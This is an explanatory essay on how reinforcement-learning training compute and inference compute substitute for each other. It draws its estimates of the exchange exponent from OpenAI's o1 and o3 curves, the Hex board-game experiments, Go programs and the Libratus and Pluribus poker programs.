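# How Reinforcement Learning Compute and Inference Compute Substitute for Each Other

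## What is traded, and how an exchange rate is measured

AI developers use compute, the arithmetic that chips perform, for both training and inference. Training comes first and happens once, while inference, which means running the finished model, uses compute every time. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. More compute for either tends to produce better answers, so a developer can partly substitute one for the other by training a model for longer or running it for longer on each question.

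The trade became commercially important in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) plotted o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against RL compute and, in a second chart, against inference compute, which is the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts. The amount of inference compute that a given amount of RL compute can replace depends on the relative steepness of two such curves.

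### One problem and the ways to spend compute on it

The exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. One of its problems shows the kind of task the compute is used for. The task is to count the ways to place some of 25 identical white chips and 25 identical black chips on a 5×5 grid, with at most one chip per cell. All chips in a row must share a colour, as must all chips in a column, and it must be impossible to add another chip without breaking these rules. There are 902 such placements, according to *2024 AIME II Problem 9* by LIVE by Po-Shen Loh.

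We can fill the grid by giving each row and each column a colour and putting a chip wherever the two agree. Of the 2^10 = 1024 ways to choose the colours, 902 work: the 30 × 30 = 900 with both colours among the rows and both among the columns, plus all-white and all-black. In the rest, the columns are all one colour and some row is not, or the other way round, which leaves room for another chip. For example, if every row is white and every column black, the grid is empty and any chip can be added.

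Language models do make this mistake. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of that name, shows work on the chips problem, which it lists under the 2025 exam, from a weak and a strong checkpoint (copies of the model saved during RL training). The weak checkpoint reaches the empty grid, concludes that no chip could be added to it, and answers 1024, which cannot be right because AIME answers never exceed 999. The strong checkpoint starts from the same false rule, but then returns to the empty grid, finds the contradiction, and tests a 1×1 board.

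Both checkpoints build on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The base model of MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main pretraining phase. Pretraining gives a model a good idea of what a combinatorics solution looks like, but it doesn't specifically reward arriving at 902.

In RL with automatically checked answers, the model writes a group of complete attempts, known as rollouts, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 rollouts per problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right rollout is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update raises the probability of the text in the right rollouts and lowers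 the probability of the text in the wrong ones, roughly in proportion to those gaps. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there are no gaps and the model learns nothing from the problem. For that reason, Microsoft AI trained only on problems where between 10% and 80% of rollouts succeeded. RL compute includes the rollouts as well as the updates, so part of training is running the model much as it would run for a user.

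After training, the most direct way to use more compute on the chips problem is to have the model write a longer chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer. Testing the 1×1 board, for example, takes extra text. A common rule of thumb is that generating each token takes two FLOP for each parameter in use. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion parameters at a time, so a 10,000-token attempt takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, and an attempt twice as long takes a little over twice that.

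Alternatively, the model can make many attempts in parallel, and a rule can choose among the answers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A majority vote doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which doesn't depend on how an answer is chosen. Working in parallel also saves time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents several agents reasoning in parallel as a way to use more compute without keeping the user waiting much longer.

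Game-playing programs use inference compute for tree search. In Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search follows a promising move, applies the network to the new position, and uses the result to revise its estimate of the moves that led there. It repeats this process, often thousands of times. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord likens the bare network to intuition, and the search to methodical reasoning built out of many intuitions. The amount of inference compute depends on how many positions the search examines.

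### From two slopes to one exponent

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents the trade as a family of constant-capability curves on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other. Each of these equal-performance curves shows all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score. The exchange rate is the steepness of the curve.

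To put a number on it, one needs a formula for the score. Test results often fall near a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude. If the score rises by a fixed number of points per order of magnitude, the relation is log-linear, and the simplest model with both kinds of compute in it is

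P = a·log10(R) + b·log10(I) + c

where P is the score in percentage points, R is RL compute, I is inference compute per task, and c absorbs everything else, including pretraining. Ten times more RL adds a points. Ten times more inference adds b.

Now hold the score fixed while R and I change. The gains and losses must cancel:

a·Δlog10(R) + b·Δlog10(I) = 0, so Δlog10(I) = −(a/b)·Δlog10(R)

The exchange exponent, r = a/b, is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of RL compute replaces. The equal-performance curve is I = K·R^(−r), where K depends on the score. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

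Suppose 10x more RL compute adds a = 15 points to a model's score, and 10x more inference compute adds b = 30. Then r = a/b = 0.5, so 10x more RL is worth 10^0.5, or about 3.2x, more inference. If the model scores 60% on AIME-style problems with 10,000 tokens per problem, then after 10x more RL it could score 75% with the same number of tokens, or 60% with about 3,200. Cutting inference tenfold while keeping the same score would take 100x more RL.

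At r = 1, a tenfold increase in RL compute would replace a tenfold increase in inference compute. Published estimates fall both above and below 1. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that 10x more training replaced about 15x of test-time search in the game Hex, an r of about 1.2. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated r at about 0.5 from OpenAI's curves. RL can still be the cheaper option when r is low, because r compares multiples rather than dollars, and multiplying a small RL bill by ten can cost less than multiplying a large inference bill by three.

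Researchers can measure r in several ways. With one curve for RL and one for inference, they can divide the slopes, as Ord did. With two models that differ only in their RL, they can compare how many tokens each needs to reach the same score. Testing many checkpoints at many inference budgets gives the most informative data, because the resulting grid traces the equal-performance curves directly, without assuming straight lines. Jones built such a grid for Hex. For leading language models, outsiders mostly have to work with the slopes and gaps in published charts, because Ord notes that companies often keep their training curves confidential.

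### Where the simple model stops holding

The formula assumes that both curves are straight on a logarithmic axis. They cannot be straight for ever, since no score exceeds 100%: with b = 30, a model at 60% would reach the maximum after about 22x more inference. Real curves are S-shaped, slow at first, steep in the middle and flat near a ceiling. For RL, Khatri and colleagues fitted the form

P(R) = P0 + (A − P0) / (1 + (Rmid/R)^B)

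in which P0 is the starting score, A the ceiling, Rmid the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness.

The slope of this curve on a logarithmic axis is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share of the total gain already achieved. This product falls from 0.25 at the midpoint to 0.09 at nine-tenths of the gain, so a slope of 15 points per order of magnitude at the midpoint falls to 5.4. If b is still 30, r falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and 10x more RL would replace about 1.5x of inference, or less as the curve flattens further. The same model on the same test thus has different exchange rates at different stages of training. The curve also depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

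It is hard to predict from the early part of an RL run whether its gains will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two RL runs up to step 200, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened and the straight line increasingly overshot it. They also proved, for a simplified model of how RL shifts a system between reasoning strategies, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. Doubling compute covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so even the run that stayed closer to the line gives little support to a forecast over two or three orders of magnitude.

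Inference curves also bend. In Hex, the returns to search were S-shaped, and search compute had a hard floor because a search must examine at least one position. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that language models' scores levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period. Equal-performance curves therefore look like a rounded L, with a usable stretch in the middle and two arms along which more of one kind of compute saves almost none of the other. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the usable stretch at "often a few orders of magnitude". The value of b also depends on the form of inference. The vote among 64 attempts multiplied o1's inference compute by 64, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, and added 9 points. This is 5 points per order of magnitude, although the starting score was already high.

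The other assumption, that RL and inference act independently, is a problem because RL changes how much a model writes. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning into far fewer tokens, then lengthened it again. A rise in score during RL can therefore partly reflect a change in inference compute. Suppose that each 10x of RL also doubles the length of the answers. With a = 15 and b = 30, the measured gain from RL will be 15 + 30 × 0.3 = 24 points per order of magnitude, and r will appear to be 0.8 instead of 0.5. When RL shortens the answers, r will appear too low. Separating the two effects requires testing every checkpoint at the same token budget.

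Training can also change how much a model gains from each extra token, and a sum of two separate terms cannot capture this effect. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which had 9x more training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a coding benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, but it suggests that r can vary by type of task.

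### Rates that are easy to confuse

The exchange rate between pretraining and inference is a separate quantity, and usually a higher one. Ord's essay for Forethought used the rule of thumb that one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 of pretraining, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/0.7, or 1.4. Ruiloba Portilla also reports 1.4, for training compute in general, from scores on a science benchmark. But the underlying token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. Tokens are also an imperfect measure here, because more pretraining often goes with a larger model, which spends more FLOP on each token, whereas RL doesn't change a model's size. Ord's rule of thumb also draws on the Hex result, although Jones's programs learned entirely by playing against themselves and had no pretraining.

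It also matters whether "10x more training" means ten times the RL compute or ten times the total training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times the RL compute would therefore have raised the total by only about a third. With r = 0.5, that increase would replace 3.2x of inference, which looks like an excellent rate when measured against total training compute but a mediocre one when measured against RL compute.

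Finally, an exchange rate measured in FLOP differs from one measured in money. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Hardware also makes the two rates diverge. Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026 include an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

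## Experiments with board games and poker

The most direct measurement of the exchange exponent comes from a board game. A researcher can train hundreds of small game-playing programs on a modest budget and change how much each one searches without retraining it. Most such programs follow AlphaZero, a system DeepMind published in 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

### How AlphaZero learns from search

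AlphaZero starts with a network of random weights and has only the rules of the game to work from. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt the system for Go and described its training in detail. The program repeats this loop:

1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. MCTS looks ahead from that position. Each search step examines one new position and adds it to the search tree as a node, and moves that lead to good positions attract more of the later steps.
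3. When the search ends, the program counts how many steps went through each move. These counts, turned into shares, are usually a better guide than the network's first guesses, and the program picks its move from them.
4. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, then stores every position with the search's shares and the final result.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's shares and its estimates move towards the actual results. The improved network goes back to step 1.

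Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 20% and move B 50%. The program runs 64 search steps. Of these, 40 go through A, because it leads to good positions, and 16 go through B. The training targets are then 62.5% for A and 25% for B. After training on many such positions, the network will rate moves like A more highly before any search, so the next search can use its 64 steps to look further ahead.

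For a single position, training reduces the quantity

(v − z)² − Σ π(m)·log p(m)

where v is the predicted result, z the actual result, p(m) the network's probability for move m, and π(m) the search's share for that move. The first term falls as the predictions improve. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares exactly. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.)

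Nearly all of the training compute goes into playing the games. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for updating the network. Neumann and Gros counted about 2,000 passes through the network to generate games for every pass that updated it (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022). AlphaZero's training is therefore mostly inference whose results end up in the weights. Eric Jang, who came to Go from robotics, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that it had always seemed mysterious that a ten-layer network could take over the work of a deep search.

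### The Hex experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. A network with two layers of 512 units, or about 500,000 parameters, was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, whereas a typical Go network of the time had about 20 million.

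The snapshots played one another, and Jones converted the results into Elo ratings. A player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of games, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%. Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero, so every weaker player has a negative rating. On the 9×9 board, random play has a rating of about −2,000.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat near random play, rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Each extra row and column raised the compute needed to rise above random play by 4x and the compute needed for perfect play by 7x, but the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same. At that rate, doubling compute adds about 150 Elo, enough to win roughly 70% of games against an opponent with half the compute.

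Elo ratings can mislead when player A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. To check for this, Jones rated every snapshot again using only its games against a single top player. The data were noisier and the slope rose to 600 Elo, but the overall shape stayed the same.

The trade-off with inference was a side experiment, which the physicist and AI researcher Jared Kaplan had suggested. Up to that point every program had used a tree of 64 nodes per move, both in training and in the rating games. Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the tree from 1 node to 512, leaving the networks unchanged. Any difference in strength between two versions of a snapshot therefore came from search during play. Jones then worked out the cheapest combinations of training and search for each rating, and fitted them with

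log10(test) = −1.2·log10(train) + 0.004·Elo + 29

where "test" is search compute and "train" is training compute, both in FLOP. The number in front of log10(train) is −r. The fitted 1.2 is a rounded form of log10(15) = 1.18, which corresponds to Jones's figure of 15x less search for 10x more training.

The formula lets us trace one equal-performance curve, such as the one for a rating of −750. A player with this rating is much better than random but beats a perfect player only about once in 76 games.

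| Training compute (FLOP) | Search compute (FLOP) | Approximate tree size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^8 | 97 nodes |
| 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 24 nodes |
| 3.2 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^7 | 6 nodes |
| 1.0 × 10^16 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 1.5 nodes |

Each row has 3.2x more training than the row above and needs about 4x less search. The tree sizes assume a network with two layers of 128 units. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refitted one of Jones's search curves, gives about 4.1 million FLOP per node for that network. Jones published rounded coefficients, so the absolute values in the table are rough, but the ratios between rows depend only on the coefficient of 1.2.

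Training can replace search only until the tree is down to one node, the minimum. Another 3.2x of training beyond the table would require a tree of 0.4 nodes, which is impossible. For this network, the curve reaches one node at about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP of training. More training after that can make the program stronger but can't reduce the compute it uses per move.

### What counts as training in Hex

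Under this formula, 10x more training compute adds 1.2/0.004 = 300 Elo if search compute is fixed, and 10x more search compute adds 1/0.004 = 250 Elo if training compute is fixed.

The figure of 300 is lower than the 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute in Jones's main result, probably because the main result fixes the number of nodes instead of the compute per move. With more training compute, it is best to make the network larger too, and a larger network needs more compute for every node. The program then uses more inference compute even though its tree still has 64 nodes. In Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.62. If Hex networks grew at that rate, the extra compute per node would add about 0.62 × 250 = 155 Elo, which is most of the 200 Elo difference.

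"Training compute" in Jones's result thus covers both longer runs and bigger networks. RL on language models is closer to training a single Hex network for longer, since pretraining has already fixed the model's size. The exponent would probably be lower than 1.2 for a long enough run, because a network of fixed size has diminishing returns. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is to train a larger network and stop well before it has finished improving.

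The exchange rate of 1.2 also applies only in the middle of the range, because each snapshot's returns to search flatten at both ends and no player can improve on perfect play. Jones tested the slope of the training curve on seven board sizes and could predict results on larger boards from smaller ones. But the trade-off formula is based only on the 9×9 board and about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Those results are good evidence that the exchange rate is steady within that range, but much weaker evidence that it would still be 1.2 on bigger boards or in other games.

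### Go, Connect Four and Pentago

In Go, search makes an even bigger difference. AlphaGo Zero, the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. With a gap of 2,130 Elo, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Noam Brown, who built poker programs before working on reasoning models at OpenAI, discussed this gap in his Stanford CS25 lecture, *Strategic Games*. He put superhuman play at around 3,600 Elo, so AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only with search. His rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo requires doubling either model size and training or the amount of search. Closing a gap of about 2,000 Elo by training alone would take nearly 17 doublings, or about 100,000x. The exact gap of 2,130 Elo gives about 220,000x.

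The rule of thumb assumes r = 1, because it gives 120 Elo for a doubling of either training or search. Gaining those 2,000 points would therefore take 100,000x more search, just as it would take 100,000x more training. So the factor of 100,000 doesn't show that search uses compute more efficiently than training in Go.

In ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues measured the effect of search by having their final model play against itself, with one side using twice as many search steps. Go programmers call these steps rollouts, although they aren't complete attempts as in RL on language models. The side with more search won 80–90% of games as white, equivalent to 250–400 Elo, but only 55–75% as black, or 35–200 Elo. Black's gain shrank almost to nothing as the number of steps rose towards 25,600. White receives 7.5 bonus points for moving second, so the figures for white probably include some advantage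 from the colour itself. To avoid pitting a model against its own copy, they also matched the final model against an earlier prototype. Again, doubling the search steps added about 200 Elo.

Dividing Brown's 120 Elo per doubling of training by 200 Elo per doubling of search gives r = 0.6, about half the Hex figure. This estimate is rough because it mixes a measurement on one program with a rule of thumb about others. We can't get a training figure from ELF OpenGo instead, because its strength varied a great deal from one point in training to the next. The estimate also assumes that Brown's doubling of "model size and training" means twice the compute. If it means four times as much, r falls to 0.3.

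Neumann and Gros measured the effect of training more carefully, in two smaller games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to line up four of them. In Pentago, players try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games, playing strength was proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.55, so a tenfold increase in compute added about 220 Elo. The same calculation for Hex gives an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 Elo. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games themselves or from the network design, since Jones increased both depth and width while Neumann and Gros increased only width.

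The main experiments did not measure r, because they used 300 search steps throughout. In an additional test, fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes received the same inference compute, so larger networks had to use smaller search trees. Strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell below the trend. With more inference compute, this point came at a larger network size. A program with little compute per move is therefore better off with a modest network and some search than with a large network and almost no search.

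Improvements in training methods also complicate comparisons between programs from different teams. According to Jang, the open-source program KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by 40x in 2020. A better method shifts the whole equal-performance curve, so a newer program may need less search than an older one even if it was trained with no more compute.

### Poker and the factor of 100,000

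Brown has also said that 20 seconds of search in a hand of poker improved a program as much as scaling it up by 100,000x. If this were treated as the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute, extra training would seem nearly useless compared with extra inference.

The Stanford lecture describes the chart behind the number. The horizontal axis is the number of "buckets", groups of similar hands that the program treats as identical. The vertical axis is exploitability, the amount a strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and played the best response. Having 100x more buckets roughly halved exploitability, while adding search cut it about sevenfold. A sevenfold cut takes log2(7) = 2.8 halvings, which at 100x each comes to about 400,000x. Brown extended the line on the chart and got about 100,000x, which is close enough given the rounded inputs. No one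 built the larger program. Brown says the first three or four years of PhD work had scaled the models up by about 100x, so most of the factor of 100,000 is extrapolation.

This research produced Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains how it worked. Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of the game, which grouped the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million buckets, an average of almost 2,000 hands each. From the third of the four rounds onwards, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and computed a new strategy for the situation it had reached, considering each hand separately.

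Search helped a great deal in their experiments. In three smaller versions of poker, it cut exploitability by a factor of 4.0 to 4.8. In the full game, the blueprint alone was about level with Baby Tartanian8, the champion program of 2016, losing by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. With search, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 thousandths. These tests compare play with and without search, so they don't measure how large a blueprint would have to be to play as well without it.

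The main reason the poker figure looks so unlike the one from Hex is that 100,000x is only half of an exchange rate. The other half is the increase in inference compute, which was also enormous. Programs without search looked up their moves in a table almost instantly. Libratus ran on 1,200 processor cores, according to the slides for Brown's thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, so 20 seconds of search on all of them would be 24,000 core-seconds. If a lookup takes one core a thousandth of a second, search uses 24 million times as much compute, or 7.4 orders of magnitude more. Five orders of magnitude of scaling would then replace 7.4 of inference, for an r of about 1.5. If a lookup takes a full second, r is about 0.9. Brown's claim is therefore compatible with a rate close to the one in Hex, though neither value of r is a real measurement, because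 a count of buckets isn't a measure of training compute.

Adding buckets was also an inefficient way to improve, because a table needs a separate entry for each bucket, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. In the last betting round, about 2,000x more buckets would have given every hand in Libratus's blueprint its own bucket. Any further improvement would have had to come from something else, such as considering more bet sizes, so the straight line on Brown's chart could not have continued for another 100,000x.

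Finally, the blueprint didn't learn from the search that Libratus used during play. AlphaZero's network learns to imitate its search at every step of training, so training and search give it much the same kind of skill. This approach was hard to use in poker because cards are hidden, so the value of a situation depends on what each player believes about the other's hand. A search that ignores these beliefs can make a player easier to exploit. In one of Brown and Sandholm's smaller games, a simpler form of search raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) later presented a general method of learning from search in games with hidden information.

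Better search algorithms reduced compute more than any trade between training and inference compute with the same algorithm. According to Brown's slides, Libratus cost about $100,000 to train. Its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores. Libratus had to search to the end of a hand, but Pluribus could stop after a few moves and estimate the rest. Pluribus needed far less training and inference compute, even though six-player poker is a much larger game.

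### How far the results carry over

The exact rules of a board game let a program work out the position after any move without error and with almost no computation, and they settle who has won. A language model can sometimes test its work by running code, but it has no simulator to work out the result of most steps in a chain of thought. Even with exact rules, extra search doesn't fix every weakness. A "ladder" in Go is a long forced chase across the board, which human beginners learn to read after a few examples. ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly, and raising its search from 1,600 steps to 6,400 reduced its mistakes without eliminating them.

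Games also make training unusually productive. In self-play the opponent improves along with the program, whereas a fixed set of problems can become too easy for a language model. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Brown said on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in 2025 that this strategy stops being a useful goal outside such games, and expected the same kind of self-play in mathematics to produce "really weird behavior".

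AlphaZero also gets more information from each example than a language model trained on checked answers does. Its search supplies a target for every legal move in every position of a game, whereas the language model gets one score for an attempt of perhaps 10,000 tokens, with no indication of which steps were good. We should therefore expect the language model to learn less from a given amount of training compute.

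The breadth of the task probably matters too. Each Hex program started from random weights and spent all of its training compute on one game and one board size. RL on a language model starts from a pretrained network and usually covers many subjects, so only part of a tenfold increase in compute goes towards any one of them. Jones explains the trade-off by saying that search has to deal with only one position, while training has to cover them all. This suggests that a broader task increases the compute needed for training relative to search.

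Hex results are in Elo and language-model results are usually percentages, but this difference shouldn't matter because an equal-performance curve depends only on which programs are equally strong. Converting the scores to another scale would relabel the curves without changing their slopes. If r were 0.5 for language models, compared with 1.2 in Hex, the gap would therefore have to come from the tasks, the training methods or measurement errors. Such a gap wouldn't be surprising, because the rough figures for Go, where programs learn in the same way as in Hex, already range from 1 down to 0.6 or less.

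## The rate read from OpenAI's published curves

The estimate of r = 0.5 for language models comes mainly from the two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1. They plot accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against RL compute (left) and inference compute (right). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and the dots in both graphs lie close to a straight line.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. The announcement also doesn't specify how much inference compute was used for each dot on the left graph, or whether the extra inference compute on the right graph went into longer chains of thought or something else. But r depends only on ratios, so we only need to know how many orders of magnitude each axis covers. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord judged that each axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude, or 100x. In November, Ord's preprint added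 a version of the graphs with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirmed the 100x.

### Ord's calculation

On Ord's reading, 100x more RL compute raises o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100x more inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80%. Ord treats the first slope as half the second, so r = 0.5 and 10x more RL compute replaces about 3x of inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000x more compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude as the 100x needed through inference.

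Without rounding, the rate is slightly higher. RL adds 33/2 = 16.5 points per order of magnitude of compute and inference adds 60/2 = 30, so r = 16.5/30 = 0.55. A gain of 60 points then takes 60/16.5 = 3.64 orders of magnitude of RL compute, or about 4,300x, which is less than half of Ord's figure.

There is a good argument for Ord's rounding, though. Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle parts of longer S-curves. On the most common kind of S-curve, the logistic, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount. Using 100x more RL raised the score from 33% to 66%, which moved the odds from about 1:2 to about 2:1, a fourfold increase. Using 100x more inference raised the score from 20% to 80%, which moved the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. On a log scale, a fourfold increase is half of a sixteenfold one, so r is very close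 to 0.5.

Small errors in reading the graphs also change the answer. The last two rows of this table assume a two-point error at both ends of both lines, in the directions that change r the most.

| Reading of the graphs | r | Inference replaced by 10x RL | RL needed to match 100x inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rounding | 0.50 | 3.2x | 10,000x |
| Straight lines, unrounded | 0.55 | 3.5x | 4,300x |
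| Logistic S-curves | 0.49 | 3.1x | 11,000x |
| RL gain 29 points, inference gain 64 | 0.45 | 2.8x | 26,000x |
| RL gain 37 points, inference gain 56 | 0.66 | 4.6x | 1,100x |

In every row, 10x more RL matches about 3x to 5x more inference. The amount of RL needed to match 100x more inference varies by a factor of more than 20, because an error in r changes an exponent. Reading the end of the RL line as 64% instead of 66% raises this amount from 4,300x to 7,400x. Ord's "3x" is therefore much more reliable than the "10,000x", which is also far beyond the 100x range of RL compute in the o1 graph.

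### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Ord found that o1's slope of about 30 points per order of magnitude of inference also roughly holds for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a mock version of AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. On some tests, some models level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a shallower one. With the same RL slope, a shallower inference slope would mean a higher r.

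The slope is much shallower when the extra compute goes into majority voting. o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, scored 44.6% on AIME with one attempt and 56.7% with a vote among 64. That is a gain of 6.7 points per order of magnitude, even though the starting score was near the middle of the scale, where gains should be easiest. Dividing o1's RL slope of 16.5 by this figure gives an r of about 2.5, so 10x more RL would be worth nearly 300x more votes. In practice, accuracy would stop improving before that many votes were added. For Minerva, an older mathematics model, the benefit of voting flattened out before 100 samples, according to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on deep reinforcement learning.

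It therefore matters a lot what OpenAI varied in the right-hand graph. *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the time of the launch, guessed that o1 generated and rated several candidates for each reasoning step, and that OpenAI varied the number of candidates to produce the graph. But the article quoted an OpenAI representative who described o1 as a "model" and "not a system". Voting can't explain the graph, because at 6.7 points per order of magnitude, 100x more votes would add about 13 points, not the 60 shown in the graph. A longer chain of thought is the most likely explanation, although a search over individual steps could be more efficient than a vote on final answers.

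The documentation for the left-hand graph also doesn't say whether o1's answers grew longer during training. If they did, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, the graph makes r look too high. In the forum discussion of his essay *How well does RL scale*, Ord noted that DeepSeek's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If o1's answers merely doubled with each 10x of RL, the extra tokens would account for 9 of the 16.5 points. r would then be 0.25, and 10x more RL would replace only 1.8x of inference.

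OpenAI may instead have held the length fixed, in which case no correction is needed. The scores suggest some limit, since the RL graph ends at about 66% while the inference graph reaches about 80%. If both graphs show the same finished model, the last point on the RL graph used about a third of the maximum inference compute. However, OpenAI's results table gives o1 a score of 74% at its maximum setting, so the graphs may come from slightly different versions of the model or the test.

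### The o3 curve

OpenAI showed a longer training curve in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. The curve covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3. Ord reads the score on another version of AIME as rising from about 26% to 88% over that range, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, close to the 16.5 from the first graph. With an inference slope of 30, this gives r = 0.52.

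The presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concluded that it almost certainly shows RL compute rather than total training compute. The first version of o1 on the curve scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training compute would probably have failed at AIME.

The curve covers a 10,000x range of RL compute, a hundred times the range of the first graph. But it tests only the RL slope, and it may not hold inference constant. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The Stanford slides describe o1 as working over seconds and o3 over minutes. If o3's score on the curve includes a full 10x of extra inference, worth 30 points, only 32 of the 62 points came from RL. The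 RL slope would then be 8 points per order of magnitude, and r would be about 0.27. This is an extreme case, because o3 was near the top of the scale, where extra inference adds less.

### Comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5 at equal scores

Comparing how much inference two models need for the same score avoids this problem. OpenAI published charts of o1 and o3 at several levels of inference, and Ord measured the horizontal gap between their trends. o3 reached the same scores with about a third as much inference. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times as much training compute as o1, so r = log10(3) = 0.48, which agrees well with the graphs.

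Ord describes the horizontal axis as tokens, but OpenAI titled the charts "Cost vs performance". If the axis is money and each o3 token cost a third less than an o1 token, a 3x saving in money would be only a 2x saving in tokens, and r would be 0.3.

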